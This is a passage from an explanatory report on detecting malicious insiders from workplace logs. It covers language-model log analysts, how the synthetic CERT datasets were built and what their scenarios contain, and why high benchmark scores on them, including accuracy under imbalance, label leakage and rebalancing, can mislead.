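Because logs can't show a person's motive, decoys test for conduct that logs can record. Inferring malicious intent from that conduct still depends on innocent people rarely triggering decoys. An employer can measure this directly, unlike the probabilities in a Bayesian network, by counting how often decoys go off and investigating the reasons.

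### Language models as log analysts

Language models can interpret logs as text, and researchers have begun using them to identify insiders without first training them on labeled cases. In one such system, *Audit-LLM*, several language-model agents divide the analysis. The survey *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) reports that Audit-LLM's accuracy was 0.961 and 0.959 on two versions of CERT's synthetic data. The second version contains 2,000 invented employees, 99 of them malicious. If the test covered all 2,000, a program that called everyone innocent would have an accuracy of 0.951.

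In *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators*, Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann (2026) describe a more structured design and test it on the second of these versions. The program divides each user's log into overlapping windows of 10 consecutive events. One language model reads each window and scores it from 0 to 1 on 17 signs, such as activity outside working hours, risky use of removable drives, and behavior that doesn't fit the person's job. In one variant, it also receives the three most similar windows from the user's recent past. A second model reads the scores for up to 20 windows in order and labels each window benign or malicious.

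The division into two steps seems to help. When Alghamdi and colleagues asked a single model to label raw records directly, without examples, the best setup had an F1 of only 31%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number, which is high only if both are high:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best two-step version had an F1 11.4 percentage points higher than the published result for *GABM*, an earlier system that assigns a separate agent to each type of log. The two results aren't directly comparable, because *GABM* classified single activities instead of windows and does not explain how it sampled innocent activity. Including past windows mainly helped the weaker of the two language models tested. Both models were fairly small, so these results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 could do.

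The test was also much easier than searching a whole company. All the windows came from the 99 malicious users, and the researchers took each user's longest run of malicious windows with up to 30 benign windows on either side. This gave 4,410 malicious windows and 5,161 benign ones. Labeling every window malicious would produce an F1 of 63% on that sample. The researchers also told the second model that malicious windows come in bursts, which is how they had selected the windows. Alghamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their precision and F1 reflect this sample and not the full population. The test included no entirely innocent employees, so it can't measure how often the system would accuse one.

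The system infers less about purpose than its list of indicators might suggest. The researchers chose the 17 signs to cover the leaks, thefts and sabotage described in the dataset's documentation, and told the second model which combinations point to which crime. For example, high scores for removable drives, sensitive files and volume together mean "USB theft". The system is therefore a kind of scenario detector that uses a language model to do the matching. The first model received email recipients and attachment details, but not the text of the messages, where a person might reveal a motive.

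The scores also come without explanations, since the instructions to both models include the words "No explanation". An analyst would see a score of 0.9 for violating policy, but not which policy or which event. Alghamdi and colleagues examined the scores with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a classification, and found that signs of file access and data theft mattered most. This shows which scores helped separate the windows. Checking their accuracy would require comparing them with what the user had done.

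Other systems do use language models to write explanations, but only after a separate detector has raised an alert. One example, cited by Alghamdi and colleagues, is *eX-NIDS*, which explains network intrusion alerts. A convincing explanation is not independent evidence, because a model could explain the engineer's 300 files equally fluently as theft or as preparation for a customer demonstration. A proper check would use cases where the purpose is known, include innocent people whose logs look like a thief's, and count how often the model gives the right reason. The survey of security uses lists made-up output and inconsistent results among the unsolved problems in log analysis with language models.

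Artificial test cases make such a check harder. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) used language models to generate system log messages, about 1% of which showed signs of an insider threat, and then to try to find those messages. The 1% share is more realistic than a sample in which nearly half the windows are malicious. But if the generating and detecting models learned from similar text, success may show only that both learned the same description of how an insider behaves.

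### What purpose adds to the engineer's case

A scenario detector could check whether the engineer who copied 300 files had also been collecting files from colleagues and discussing a new company with them. A Bayesian network could factor in her resignation, though the size of the adjustment would be largely a guess. A decoy among the 300 files would be better evidence against her, unless she had copied the whole folder without looking. A language model with access to her messages might find the customer's request for the designs, which could give the analyst a reason to drop the case. The other methods would probably miss that request.

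## How were the CERT insider threat datasets made, and what do they contain?

Noever used classifiers, and Alghamdi and colleagues used language models, to look for insiders among fictional employees. The CERT group and ExactData, a company in Rochester, New York, created these employees for ADAMS with a program that simulates an office. The published collection, CERT Division's *Insider Threat Test Dataset* (2020), includes an answer key that identifies the malicious users and describes what they did.

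ADAMS needed the combined logs of every workstation in a large organization over 500 days. To supply these, a real organization would have had to record its employees and show the records to outside researchers. Glasser and Lindauer, who worked on the simulation for ExactData and CERT, point out that masking the data, for example by removing names, makes it less useful for testing and still leaves some privacy risk. Logs of real malicious insiders are even harder to get, and Glasser and Lindauer describe sources of them as "rare or non-existent".

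Some small collections of real data did exist. Schonlau's dataset of Unix commands contained nothing about files, emails or relationships between people. Ben Salem and Stolfo had recorded file use and other activity on personal computers, but from only 18 users and some masqueraders. Neither collection was suitable for testing a detector that looks for a resentful engineer emailing designs to a competitor.

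Artificial data avoided these problems. Researchers who weren't eligible to see a company's records could use it anywhere, repeat one another's experiments, and check their results against known answers.

### Inside the generator

Some older programs for producing security test data operate real software on a virtual machine, and the machine's monitoring tools write the logs. ExactData's generator simulates both the employees and the monitoring software, and writes the log entries directly.

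The simplest way to generate a log is to match observable quantities, such as the average number of files a real person saves to a removable drive each day. A more ambitious approach is to simulate hidden causes, such as motives and preferences, and generate the activity from them, which requires a theory of human behavior. Glasser and Lindauer combined models of observable behavior, findings from published studies, and their own theories, which they call "unvalidated but plausible".

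The program's relationship graph links people through reporting lines, departments, technical support and friendship. Its asset graph links people to computers, removable drives, files and printers. In release 4.2 of the data, each of the 1,000 employees has a computer, and some also use a pool of 100 shared machines, according to *Release 4, Dataset 2 Notes*.

A behavior model determines how people use these assets. In release 4.2, every employee has a usual start time and length of workday, and those who use removable drives have a usual number of uses per day. Fewer people work on weekends and public holidays, but the program doesn't simulate personal vacations. These steady habits make the data easier than real logs for a detector that compares people with their own past, because innocent changes in behavior cause many of its false alarms.

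A communications model generates emails based on relationships. An employee's job determines how many emails they send, and a small percentage go to someone chosen at random.

The topic model supplies the text. Glasser and Lindauer treated each of a set of Wikipedia articles as a topic and used a standard formula, TF-IDF, to find its most characteristic words. In its common form, the weight of word *t* in article *d* is

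$$w(t,d)=\text{tf}(t,d)\times\ln\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

where tf is the number of times the word appears in the article, *N* is the number of articles, and df is the number of articles that contain the word. Suppose there are 10,000 articles, and one about jet engines uses "turbine" 20 times and "engine" 40 times. If 50 articles contain "turbine" and 1,000 contain "engine", their weights are about 106 and 92. A word that appears in every article, such as "the", has a weight of zero.

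The program wrote each email by choosing a length and a mix of topics, then drawing words at random, favoring those with high weights. An employee interested in jet engines and sailing might send "turbine harbor thrust mast compressor". Later versions drew whole sentences instead, but the text in release 4.2 is still a list of keywords.

A psychometric model gives each employee fixed scores for five personality traits and a level of job satisfaction that can change. Extroversion affects how many friends an employee has, and conscientiousness affects late arrivals. The researchers took the traits and their effects from two studies of personality and misconduct at work. These findings may not hold in another workforce, as Axelrad and colleagues found with conscientiousness.

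The program also places decoy files on the simulated computers. Finally, it adds threat scenarios that the team developed with counterintelligence experts. There are only a few different scenarios because someone had to write each one and extend the program by hand to produce it.

### From a layoff to an upload

Glasser and Lindauer describe one scenario in detail. An employee becomes dissatisfied with his job after layoffs remove most of his group. Angry at the company, he uploads documents to Dropbox, an online storage service, planning to profit from them.

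| Step in the story | What appears in the data |
|---|---|
| The company lays off his colleagues | Their activity stops and they disappear from the staff directory |
| His job satisfaction falls | Nothing directly |
| He becomes less punctual | His logon and logoff times change |
| He uploads documents | The web log shows uploads to Dropbox |
| He plans to profit from them | Nothing |

The early steps appear to follow from general rules of the simulation, in which losing colleagues affects job satisfaction and satisfaction affects punctuality. Suppose a layoff removes 8 members of a team of 12, and only one of the remaining four is malicious. All four should become less satisfied and tend to arrive later, so lateness could help a detector find the team but not identify which member is the thief.

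The upload is better evidence, but it doesn't reveal his plan. Someone who feared the next round of layoffs and saved samples of his own work for job interviews could leave the same entry in the web log. Researchers know this employee is malicious because the answer key identifies him.

### The releases and their scenarios

The numbers in a dataset's name identify the generator release and the dataset, so 4.2 is the second dataset from release 4. Later releases generally keep the features of earlier ones and add more. In *TA-insiderthreat*, Kovar (2015) counted ten datasets. The table compares three of them.

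| | 4.2 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Start and end | January 2010 to May 2011 | January 2010 to June 2011 | January 2010 to June 2011 |
| Logons and logoffs | 0.85 million | 1.81 million | 3.53 million |
| Emails | 2.63 million | 17.36 million | 10.99 million |
| Web events | 28.43 million | 58.96 million | 117.03 million |
| Removable drives connected or disconnected | 0.41 million | 0.84 million | 1.55 million |
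| File events | 0.45 million | 0.89 million | 2.01 million |
| Malicious users | 70 | 99 | 5 |
| Share of employees | 7% | 5% | 0.125% |
| Malicious users in scenarios 1 to 5 | 30, 30, 10, 0, 0 | 29, 30, 10, 30, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The scenarios are:

1. An employee who has never used removable drives or worked after hours starts doing both. He uploads data to WikiLeaks and leaves the company soon afterward.
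2. An employee browses job websites and asks a competitor for work. Before leaving, she copies data to a removable drive, which she uses far more often than before.
3. A disgruntled system administrator downloads a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, and uses a removable drive to put it on his supervisor's computer. The next day he logs in as the supervisor, sends an alarming email to a large number of people, and leaves.
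4. An employee logs on to a colleague's computer, looks for interesting files and emails them to a home address. This happens more and more often over three months.
5. An employee whose group has suffered heavy layoffs uploads documents to Dropbox for personal gain.

These scenarios cover leaks, theft and sabotage, but not the clerk who falsifies payments and stays in the job for years.

Jurišić and Tomičić (2026) reviewed 131 studies in *The Cert Dataset Decade*, and nearly half of them used release 4.2. The release's makers warned that it was a "dense needles" dataset with an unrealistically large amount of malicious activity. They also wrote in their notes that it contains two instances of insider threats, which can't be right if it has 70 malicious users. That line may be left over from an earlier release, since they wrote in the same notes that they had just added another scenario.

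Jurišić and Tomičić consider release 6.2 more realistic because only 1 employee in 800 is malicious. This low rate reproduces the difficulty of finding a rare case, but the dataset's makers chose it too, so it isn't an estimate of how common malicious insiders are.

In release 4.2, the file log records only copies to removable drives, so an employee who opened a thousand documents to read them would leave no entry in it. The whole company copies about 890 files on an average day. If the engineer from the earlier example worked there, her 300 files would be about a third of that total.

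Departures also help identify malicious employees. All three scenarios in release 4.2 end with the malicious employee leaving. According to Noever, another 13% of employees leave without having done anything malicious. About 35% of those who leave are therefore malicious, compared with 7% of all employees.

### Were any of the employees real?

Noever describes the CERT data as combining case studies with "actual benign users sampled anonymously from a defense corporation". Packt's *insider threat detection*, a textbook passage, contains nearly the same claim, with "neutral clients" for "benign users" and "secretly obtained" for "sampled anonymously". The similar wording suggests that the passage repeats Noever or a shared source and does not independently confirm the claim.

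CERT's description of the collection says that both the background activity and the malicious users are synthetic. Glasser and Lindauer write that nobody needs to worry about people being identified from the data, because it "is not, nor never was, real". They also say they had no comparable real data, even with names removed, to guide their choices.

Noever probably confused these datasets with the real company data that ADAMS used later. Lindauer worked on both. In *Simulating Malicious Insiders in Real Host-Monitored User Data*, Wallnau, Lindauer and colleagues (2014) describe adding fictional activity to the records of real users, whom they cast as characters in fictional crimes.

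Noever's figures support this explanation. He reports about 1,000 logged activities per employee per day, and says that 0.2% of users and 0.08% of user-days are malicious. Senator and colleagues gave the same three figures for the real company in the ADAMS tests. These figures don't fit release 4.2, which Noever analyzed. That release has about 33 million events for 1,000 employees over 500 days, or about 66 per employee per day, and Noever himself puts its share of malicious employees at about 7%.

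The mistake affected how he interpreted his results. Six common warning signs produced mostly false alarms on the data, and the background activity that caused them was invented. He took that activity to be real network use, and suggested that mixing it with invented threats might be one reason for the false alarms.

### Where the makers thought the data fell short

Without real logs to copy, Glasser and Lindauer had to choose most of the program's settings themselves, and they call these choices "largely ad hoc". These would include how many employees use removable drives and how often someone works late. The main exception was the handling of decoys, which they based on statistics from Ben Salem and Stolfo's study of real users.

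The data were also much cleaner than the real logs that ADAMS later used. The makers expected real logs to contain errors, so they added some on purpose. In release 4.2, for example, the program leaves out a small number of logons, and some removable drives have no recorded disconnection because the user switched off the computer first. These errors differed in kind from those the real monitoring software made, but they did prepare researchers to deal with unreliable records.

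The makers were more disappointed with the text, which they had hoped would help researchers who analyze topics and emotions in writing. Realistic text was harder to generate than they expected. They warn that text made by drawing words or sentences by topic is useful only for testing topic analysis, and that sentiment analysis would need a different approach.

Noever nevertheless scored the words in release 4.2 as positive or negative and reported that employee sentiment was an important predictor. An employee assigned an interest in military history could score as unhappy because articles about wars contain many negative words. The scenario writers may also have written angry words for the malicious users. Neither explanation would mean that real insiders write unhappier emails.

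The social network was unrealistic for a different reason. In many real networks, a few people have a great many connections and most have few. The share of people with *k* connections often follows a power law, roughly proportional to

$$k^{-\alpha}$$

If α is 2, people with 10 connections are a quarter as common as people with 5. Glasser and Lindauer could reproduce this pattern in the friendship network by directly choosing how many friends each person had. When they added managers, departments and projects, the pattern disappeared from the combined network. They suggest that future programs start with a network that has this pattern and then decide which links are friendships and which are work relationships.

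They also note that the research behind these power laws didn't cover friendships within an office, so a real office might not follow them either. In release 4.2, groups of employees visit similar websites, but these groups are unrelated to who emails whom, although colleagues on the same project might well email each other and visit similar websites. This is a clearer problem for detectors that find peer groups from both emails and web use.

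*Chimera* (2025), which describes a newer generator based on language models, points out that synthetic datasets also often lack network traffic and records of programs' requests to the operating system. As an improvement, Glasser and Lindauer proposed basing normal activity on measurements of real employees and malicious activity on the logs of real insiders. They recognized that using real insiders' logs might be impossible, but thought that basing normal activity on real measurements would be worthwhile even with invented threats.

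### Confirming a detection and discovering a sign

Glasser and Lindauer argue that data can be realistic only for a particular use. For example, the text of the emails doesn't matter in a confirmatory test that checks whether a detector finds the heaviest users of removable drives. In release 6.2, the heaviest 0.1% of users are four people, whom an engineer can identify by counting drive connections.

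Testing whether those users are more likely to be malicious is exploratory. A researcher can calculate an answer from the CERT data, but the makers determined that answer when they wrote the scenarios. All 70 malicious users in release 4.2 use a removable drive, because all three scenarios include one. The share is 69 out of 99 (70%) in release 5.2 and 3 out of 5 in release 6.2. It fell because the writers added scenarios that use email and Dropbox.

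The makers also decided how often innocent employees use removable drives, so they set both terms of the likelihood ratio. According to Glasser and Lindauer, success on such data shows at best that a detector can find threats that match the makers' own models of malicious and normal behavior.

This limit may explain why the University of Maryland team did better on CERT's synthetic data once it looked for changes in a person's own behavior. According to the notes for release 4.2, deviations from a user's normal use of removable drives "can be considered significant". If the team's datasets followed similar rules, the improvement reflected a choice CERT made when designing the data.

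For a confirmatory test, the makers of the data need to know what the detector is designed to find, so that they can include it. In an exploratory test, knowing this could lead them to build in the pattern that the detector's designers hope to discover. Glasser and Lindauer compromised by asking the ADAMS teams what seemed unrealistic and what they wanted added, then adjusting the program. This made the data more useful for developing those teams' detectors, but less independent as a test of their theories. Glasser and Lindauer report that, in the teams' experience, exploratory uses of the data "are not fruitful".

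## Do near-perfect scores on the CERT data show that detectors work?

A near-perfect score on the CERT data usually means that a detector identified a few scripted attacks in a simulated, orderly office. Some high scores mean even less, because the researchers let the answers leak into the training data or tested on a much higher proportion of malicious cases than the dataset contains. Stricter tests have produced lower scores that are easier to interpret.

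### Perfect recall on two insiders

*Deep Learning for Unsupervised Insider Threat Detection in Structured Cybersecurity Data Streams* (Tuor, Kaplan and colleagues, 2017) was an early deep-learning study and stricter than many later ones. It used release 6.2, which has 5 malicious employees among 4,000. The researchers counted 408 kinds of activity for each user each day and trained neural networks to reproduce the counts. The networks kept learning as each new day arrived, as they would in a live system. The researchers chose settings on the first 418 days and tested on the last 98, leaving out weekends.

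They assumed that analysts could review a fixed number of user-days every day and would always recognize a malicious one. With a budget of 425 a day, two of their networks and an isolation forest, a much simpler method, found all 20 malicious user-days in the test period. Over about 70 weekdays, analysts would have to review nearly 30,000 user-days, or about 1,500 for each malicious one.

Perfect recall here also means finding 20 malicious days that belong to at most two people. The test period began in late February 2011. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) gives the months in which the malicious employees of release 6.2 were active, and only two were active after December 2010.

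Tuor and colleagues call their method unsupervised and say they used the labels only for evaluation. But they chose settings, such as the number of layers, by measuring recall on the earlier period, which contained 27 malicious user-days. A company that had never caught an insider couldn't tune a detector this way.

The researchers compared methods by adding up recall at budgets of 25, 50, 75 and so on up to 1,000, for a maximum score of 40. Their best network scored 35.7 and the isolation forest 34.8. With so few malicious days, that difference is too small to show that the network is better. A recurrent network, which retains information from a person's earlier days, scored 35.6, no better than a network without memory. The researchers suspected that memory didn't help because the CERT data contain too few patterns that unfold over several days. Adding each person's role, department and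 supervisor made the recurrent network slightly worse, perhaps because the data are simple enough that a detector can work without them.

### The same alarms, counted by day and by person

In *Machine learning based Insider Threat Modelling and Detection*, Le and Zincir-Heywood (2019) trained supervised classifiers on release 5.2. To imitate a company with few confirmed cases, they used labels for at most 400 of the 2,000 employees, and only from the first 37 weeks. The labeled employees included about 34 of the 99 malicious ones. The researchers tested the classifiers on later weeks, and the percentages they reported are consistent with testing on the other 65 malicious employees. The classifiers therefore had to recognize culprits they had not seen in training, though these followed the same four scripts as the culprits they had seen.

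Their random forest caught only 37.5% of malicious user-days, but it flagged at least one malicious day for 79.7% of the malicious people (about 52 of 65) and wrongly flagged only about 6 innocent employees. The same alarms gave an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of about 0.53 by day and 0.85 by person. The score by person is closer to what an investigator needs.

Counting by person can also make a detector look worse. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, correctly classified 99.3% of innocent user-days but flagged 8.4% of innocent employees at least once. If its errors had fallen on days at random, about three quarters of innocent employees would have been flagged at least once, so it must have flagged some of the same people repeatedly.

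More recent results vary widely. DS-IID, a 2025 model that combines a recurrent network with an autoencoder, is among the high scorers. *Chimera*, the paper on a newer data generator, reports that DS-IID reached 97.1% accuracy and an F1 of 0.955 in the paper's own test on release 6.2. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) reports a much lower F1 of about 0.68 on release 4.2, scored by person. That is still about 22 times the F1 of one of the paper's baselines, which raised few false alarms but found almost no insiders. The paper mistakenly describes the CERT data as coming from a real enterprise.

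| Test | Release | Unit scored | Training and test data | Malicious cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuor and colleagues, neural network | 6.2 | User-day | Settings chosen on days 1–418, test on days 419–516 | 20 user-days in the test | 100% recall at 425 flags a day |
| Le and Zincir-Heywood, random forest | 5.2 | User-day | Up to 400 people in the first 37 weeks, test on later weeks | 1,307 user-days in the whole release | 37.5% recall, 88% precision |
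| The same random forest | 5.2 | Person | The same | About 65 people in the test | 79.7% recall, 90.2% precision |
| *Chimera*, DS-IID | 6.2 | User-day | 90% for training and validation, 10% for testing | 5 people in the whole release | 97.1% accuracy, F1 of 0.955 |
| *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* | 4.2 | Person | Method developed on another simulation | 70 people in the whole release | F1 of about 0.68 |

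DS-IID has the highest F1 in the table, but this doesn't make it the best detector, because the tests used different releases and units. The recall that Tuor and colleagues report also depends on how many user-days an analyst reviews. Even a comparison on one release can be unreliable, because researchers disagree about what it contains. *Insight-LLM* (2025) counts 7,316 malicious activities in release 4.2, while *MambaITD* (2025) counts 7,323. That difference is trivial, but *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* lists 29 malicious employees in release 6.2, which has only 5. Release 5.2 has 29 in its first scenario, so the researchers may have confused the two releases.

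### How to be 99.9% accurate by flagging nobody

Accuracy is the share of all cases that a detector labels correctly. When nearly every case is innocent, a program that flags nothing is nearly always right. The table shows how accurate such a program would be, using counts from Le and Zincir-Heywood, *Insight-LLM*, and Tuor and colleagues.

| Release and unit | Malicious | Total | Accuracy of flagging nothing |
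|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2, people | 99 | 2,000 | 95.05% |
| 5.2, user-weeks | 552 | 142,124 | 99.61% |
| 5.2, user-days | 1,307 | 693,762 | 99.81% |
| 5.2, single activities | 10,306 | 79,856,664 | 99.987% |
| 6.2, people | 5 | 4,000 | 99.875% |
| 6.2, events in the last 98 days | 236 | 23,659,502 | 99.999% |

The useless program can even have higher accuracy than a very good detector. In the last row, it makes 236 errors by flagging nothing. A detector that caught all 236 malicious events but raised 1,000 false alarms among more than 23 million innocent ones would make 1,000 errors, so its accuracy would be lower.

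Jurišić and Tomičić found that most studies now report F1 or AUC instead of accuracy. This is an improvement, but F1 depends heavily on the mix of malicious and benign cases in the test data.

### What rebalancing does to precision

DS-IID's accuracy of 97.1% on release 6.2 would be worse than flagging nothing if the test had kept the release's natural proportions. The other published figures suggest that it didn't. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall and *q* the share of test cases that are malicious. Missed cases make up *q*(1 − *R*) of the test, and false alarms make up *qR*(1 − *P*)/*P*. Together they account for all the errors, so

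$$q=\frac{1-A}{(1-R)+R(1-P)/P}$$

With a precision of 0.960 and a recall of 0.950, *q* is about 32%. But Tuor and colleagues counted only 47 malicious user-days among more than a million in release 6.2.

The preprint of *Chimera* says that the researchers kept the original proportions, which is hard to reconcile with these results. Its results for three other detectors on the same data also imply that 49% to 66% of the cases were malicious. Each result is an average of five runs, so the calculation is approximate, but averaging is unlikely to explain such large differences.

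The same figures imply that DS-IID wrongly flagged about 1.9% of innocent cases. If its error rates stayed the same in a population where 5 in 4,000 cases were malicious, its precision would fall from 96% to about 6%, and its F1 from 0.955 to 0.11. Both scores would fall only because there would be many more innocent cases for each malicious one.

Randomly rebalancing the test set doesn't change recall, the false positive rate or AUC, apart from sampling error, so these measures are easier to compare between tests.

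Rebalancing the training data, by contrast, is often useful. *MambaITD* applies SMOTE, a method that creates artificial malicious cases by blending similar real ones, only to the training data. Creating the artificial cases before splitting the data would be a mistake, because the training data could then contain a blend made from a case in the test data.

Some samples leave out most of the innocent employees. *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* uses only malicious employees from release 6.2, so that part of the experiment can't measure how often the detector would flag an innocent person. The paper also takes ten employees at random from release 5.2. About 5% of the employees in that release are malicious, so such a sample has a 60% chance of containing no malicious employees.

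### When the training data contain the answers

Suppose a researcher assigns 80% of user-days at random to the training data and the rest to the test. In release 5.2, a malicious employee in scenario 4, who emails a colleague's files home, has about 11 malicious days on average. If a person has *k* such days, the probability that some fall on each side of the split is

$$1-0.8^k-0.2^k$$

For 11 days, this probability is 91%. In scenario 2, an employee looks for a new job and copies data to a drive. The average there is about 29 days, and the probability is 99.8%.

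This allows a classifier to score well by recognizing the person. Release 6.2 has 246 supervisors for 4,000 employees, so a supervisor's name narrows a record to about 16 people, and adding a job title may narrow it to one. If the training data label nine of that person's days malicious, the classifier can correctly flag the other two malicious days without learning anything about theft, but it would not help find the next thief, who has a different supervisor.

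Splitting the data by date is better. *Insight-LLM* and *RMSL* (2025) both train on 2010 and test on the first half of 2011, so they don't use the future to predict the past. But an employee who steals from December to February still appears in both periods. Keeping all of each person's data on one side of the split prevents this.

Testing a classifier on people left out of its training data doesn't solve the problem of repeated scripts. All 30 people in scenario 2 of release 5.2 commit the same kind of theft, so a classifier trained on 10 of them has a good description of the other 20. To find out whether it can recognize an unfamiliar crime, a researcher would have to leave a whole scenario out of the training data.

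Labels can also leak into training when the training data contains no malicious examples. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025) trains on data with every anomaly removed, which requires knowing where the anomalies are. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (2026) trains an autoencoder on the malicious employees' normal periods before and after their attacks. An employer could do this only if it already knew who the insiders were and when they had acted.

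That design makes more sense as a controlled experiment on how a detector responds to attacks of different lengths and densities, which the CERT scenarios provide. The results can help explain why a method misses short attacks, but they aren't an estimate of how many insiders an employer would catch.

### What a review of 131 studies found

Jurišić and Tomičić argue that heavy use of release 4.2 has created a "performance bubble". Less than a quarter of the studies they reviewed used release 6.2, where malicious employees are much rarer. The studies also divided their data differently and kept different proportions of innocent cases. The reviewers conclude that it is nearly impossible to say which method is best.

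They also found that the choice of features mattered more than model complexity. Well-tuned combinations of decision trees often did about as well as deep learning, with much less computation. Similarly, the neural networks that Tuor and colleagues tested barely beat an isolation forest.

Few studies reported how long a detector took to find an insider, or how many alerts an analyst would have to review first. A detector with an excellent F1 score might still raise its first alarm after the insider has left with the files.

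The review is good evidence that the published scores aren't comparable, but weaker evidence of how inflated they are, because it compares published results without rerunning the detectors. Measuring the inflation would require testing the same detector on the same data, first with a random split, then with a split by person, and then with a whole scenario left out.

Testing every detector on release 6.2 would not settle the question either. That release has five malicious employees, one per scenario. Splitting the data by person therefore has the advantage of separating the scenarios too, but a detector that catches 55% of such people on average would still catch all five about 5% of the time. Le and Zincir-Heywood planned to train their classifiers on release 5.2 and test them on 5.1 and 6.2. This is a sensible check, but release 5.1 also has only one malicious employee per scenario, so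 one extra detection would raise recall by 25 percentage points on 5.1 and 20 on 6.2.

### A company staffed by language models

*Chimera* tries to make the data more realistic. Its generator gives each simulated employee a job, a personality and a computer account, and uses language models to act as the employees. These agents hold meetings, plan their days, write emails and code, and change their schedules after talking to one another. Real software runs in a separate container for each employee, and monitoring tools record what happens.

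The researchers simulated a month at a game developer, a finance firm and a medical institution, each with 20 employees. They included 15 kinds of attack based on public cases. Twelve were single attacks, including theft, sabotage, fraud and accidental leaks, and three combined several methods. The attackers kept doing their ordinary jobs and chose suitable moments to act.

According to the abstract of the *Chimera* preprint, existing detectors had an average F1 of 0.83 on the new data and 0.99 on CERT. But the F1 scores in the preprint's own table average about 0.76 on the new data and 0.93 on CERT, and no detector reaches 0.99. The abstract of the version published in 2026 drops both figures and describes performance only as "substantially lower". Detectors did worse on the new data by either set of figures, but the averages of 0.83 and 0.99 are unreliable.

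Four detectors trained on CERT did poorly when tested on a different dataset. Three of them flagged every case, so their precision of 0.30 was the share of test cases that were malicious. Their F1 was 0.46. DS-IID, which had scored 0.955 on CERT, did hardly better, with an F1 of about 0.47.

This is good evidence that a detector can do very well on CERT without learning anything that carries over to another organization. But part of the failure may come from the difference in log volume. Release 6.2 has about 65 events per employee per day, while the *Chimera* logs have thousands of times as many. If the researchers didn't rescale the counts, almost any day in the *Chimera* logs would look extreme to a detector trained on CERT.

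The preprint also claims that detectors trained on the new data generalize better. DS-IID did, with an F1 of 0.74 to 0.80 on the other datasets. But its precision was 0.850 or 0.851 in all nine of these tests, which suggests that something other than the data, perhaps a chosen threshold, fixed the value. The three simpler detectors had accuracies of only 26% to 39% when trained on the new data and tested on CERT.

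### Does realistic mean real?

In *Chimera*, five security experts also rated the realism of 100 log entries from each of three datasets on a scale from 1 to 5. CERT averaged 1.78, the paper's new dataset 4.20, and TWOS 4.25. The TWOS logs come from real people, university students who competed in six teams for five days.

The experts largely agreed. Their main complaint about CERT was its meaningless text, and one sample email in the paper describes the plot of a ballet. A language model can easily write better text. But how well a detector works depends on whether innocent employees copy files as often as they would in a real company and whether thieves behave differently from innocent employees, and an expert can't tell either from reading single entries.

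The researchers found the timing of activity more realistic in CERT than in TWOS, even though TWOS had real participants. CERT's simulated employees keep normal office hours, while the TWOS students were active around the clock because they were in a competition. The TWOS organizers also masked private details, which left many messages short and incomplete.

*Chimera* is also synthetic, and its employees' habits depend on the language model used to simulate them. In the simulated technology company, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o finished work at 19:48 on average, and those running on DeepSeek V3 at 22:47. The DeepSeek agents sometimes stayed until midnight because they got stuck in loops revising documents. A detector that treated late work as suspicious would therefore give different results on the two versions of the company simply because they used different models.

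Other datasets have different gaps. Los Alamos National Laboratory released 58 days of real login and network records, but according to *Chimera*, they don't cover what people did in applications such as email. WUIL combines real activity on Windows computers with simulated intruders, so it is suitable for testing whether detectors can catch masqueraders, but not traitors. The DARPA-supported OpTC dataset contains red-team attacks, but the enterprise was simulated.

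### In defense of synthetic benchmarks

*Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (2020) points out that no comprehensive real dataset is publicly available, so without synthetic data most researchers would have no data to test detectors on. Shared data also make results easier to compare. Dalhousie University hosts features already extracted from release 5.2 of the CERT data, by session, day and week, so that different teams can use the same inputs.

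A synthetic benchmark can also reveal a detector's faults with little effort. A detector that misses a scripted employee suddenly copying files to a drive every night, when habits in the data are otherwise very steady, probably isn't ready for a real company. But a failure is informative only if the data include what the detector is designed to use. A method that relies on the meaning of emails could fail on CERT because the emails have no meaning, and one that relies on long sequences could fail because the data contain few.

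A generator can also produce many companies. The CERT releases are fixed, so after more than a decade of published results, researchers know their scenarios well. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) criticizes CERT for this, and for lacking social engineering, thefts prepared in several stages, and modern workplace records such as chat threads. Its generator can produce new labeled cases with different company sizes, threats and amounts of noise. Researchers could then test a detector on a company its designers had never seen, which would be much better than running it on release 4.2 again.

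The existing data still allow a useful test. A researcher could train a classifier on scenarios 1 to 3 of release 5.2, using only the first half of the period, and test it on different people in the second half. The test set would include malicious employees from scenario 4 and all the innocent employees not used for training, in their natural proportions. The researcher would choose every setting, including the alarm threshold, before looking at the test labels.

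The results should include how many malicious people the detector finds with a fixed amount of daily review, how many innocent people it flags, and how long after the first malicious act it raises the first alarm. Separate figures for each scenario would show whether it finds unfamiliar kinds of crime or only the kinds it was trained on.

The researcher should also run the same test with an isolation forest and with a simple rule, such as flagging anyone who starts using removable drives after months without them. The rule might do well, since the makers of the CERT data wrote that kind of change into some of their scenarios. If a neural network can't beat the rule, its high score is due more to the scripted scenarios than to the network.

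## What does the rarity of true insiders do to a detector's alarms?

Nearly all of a detector's alarms can be false even if it makes few mistakes, because nearly everyone it examines is innocent. Rebalanced test sets hide this problem. In the ADAMS tests, only 0.08% of user-days contained planted activity, and a real company may have a smaller share.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose a detector examines *N* user-days, of which a share π is malicious. With recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, it raises *N*π*r* true alarms and *N*(1 − π)*f* false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives precision, and the result is Bayes' rule for the probability that a flagged day is malicious:

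$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}$$

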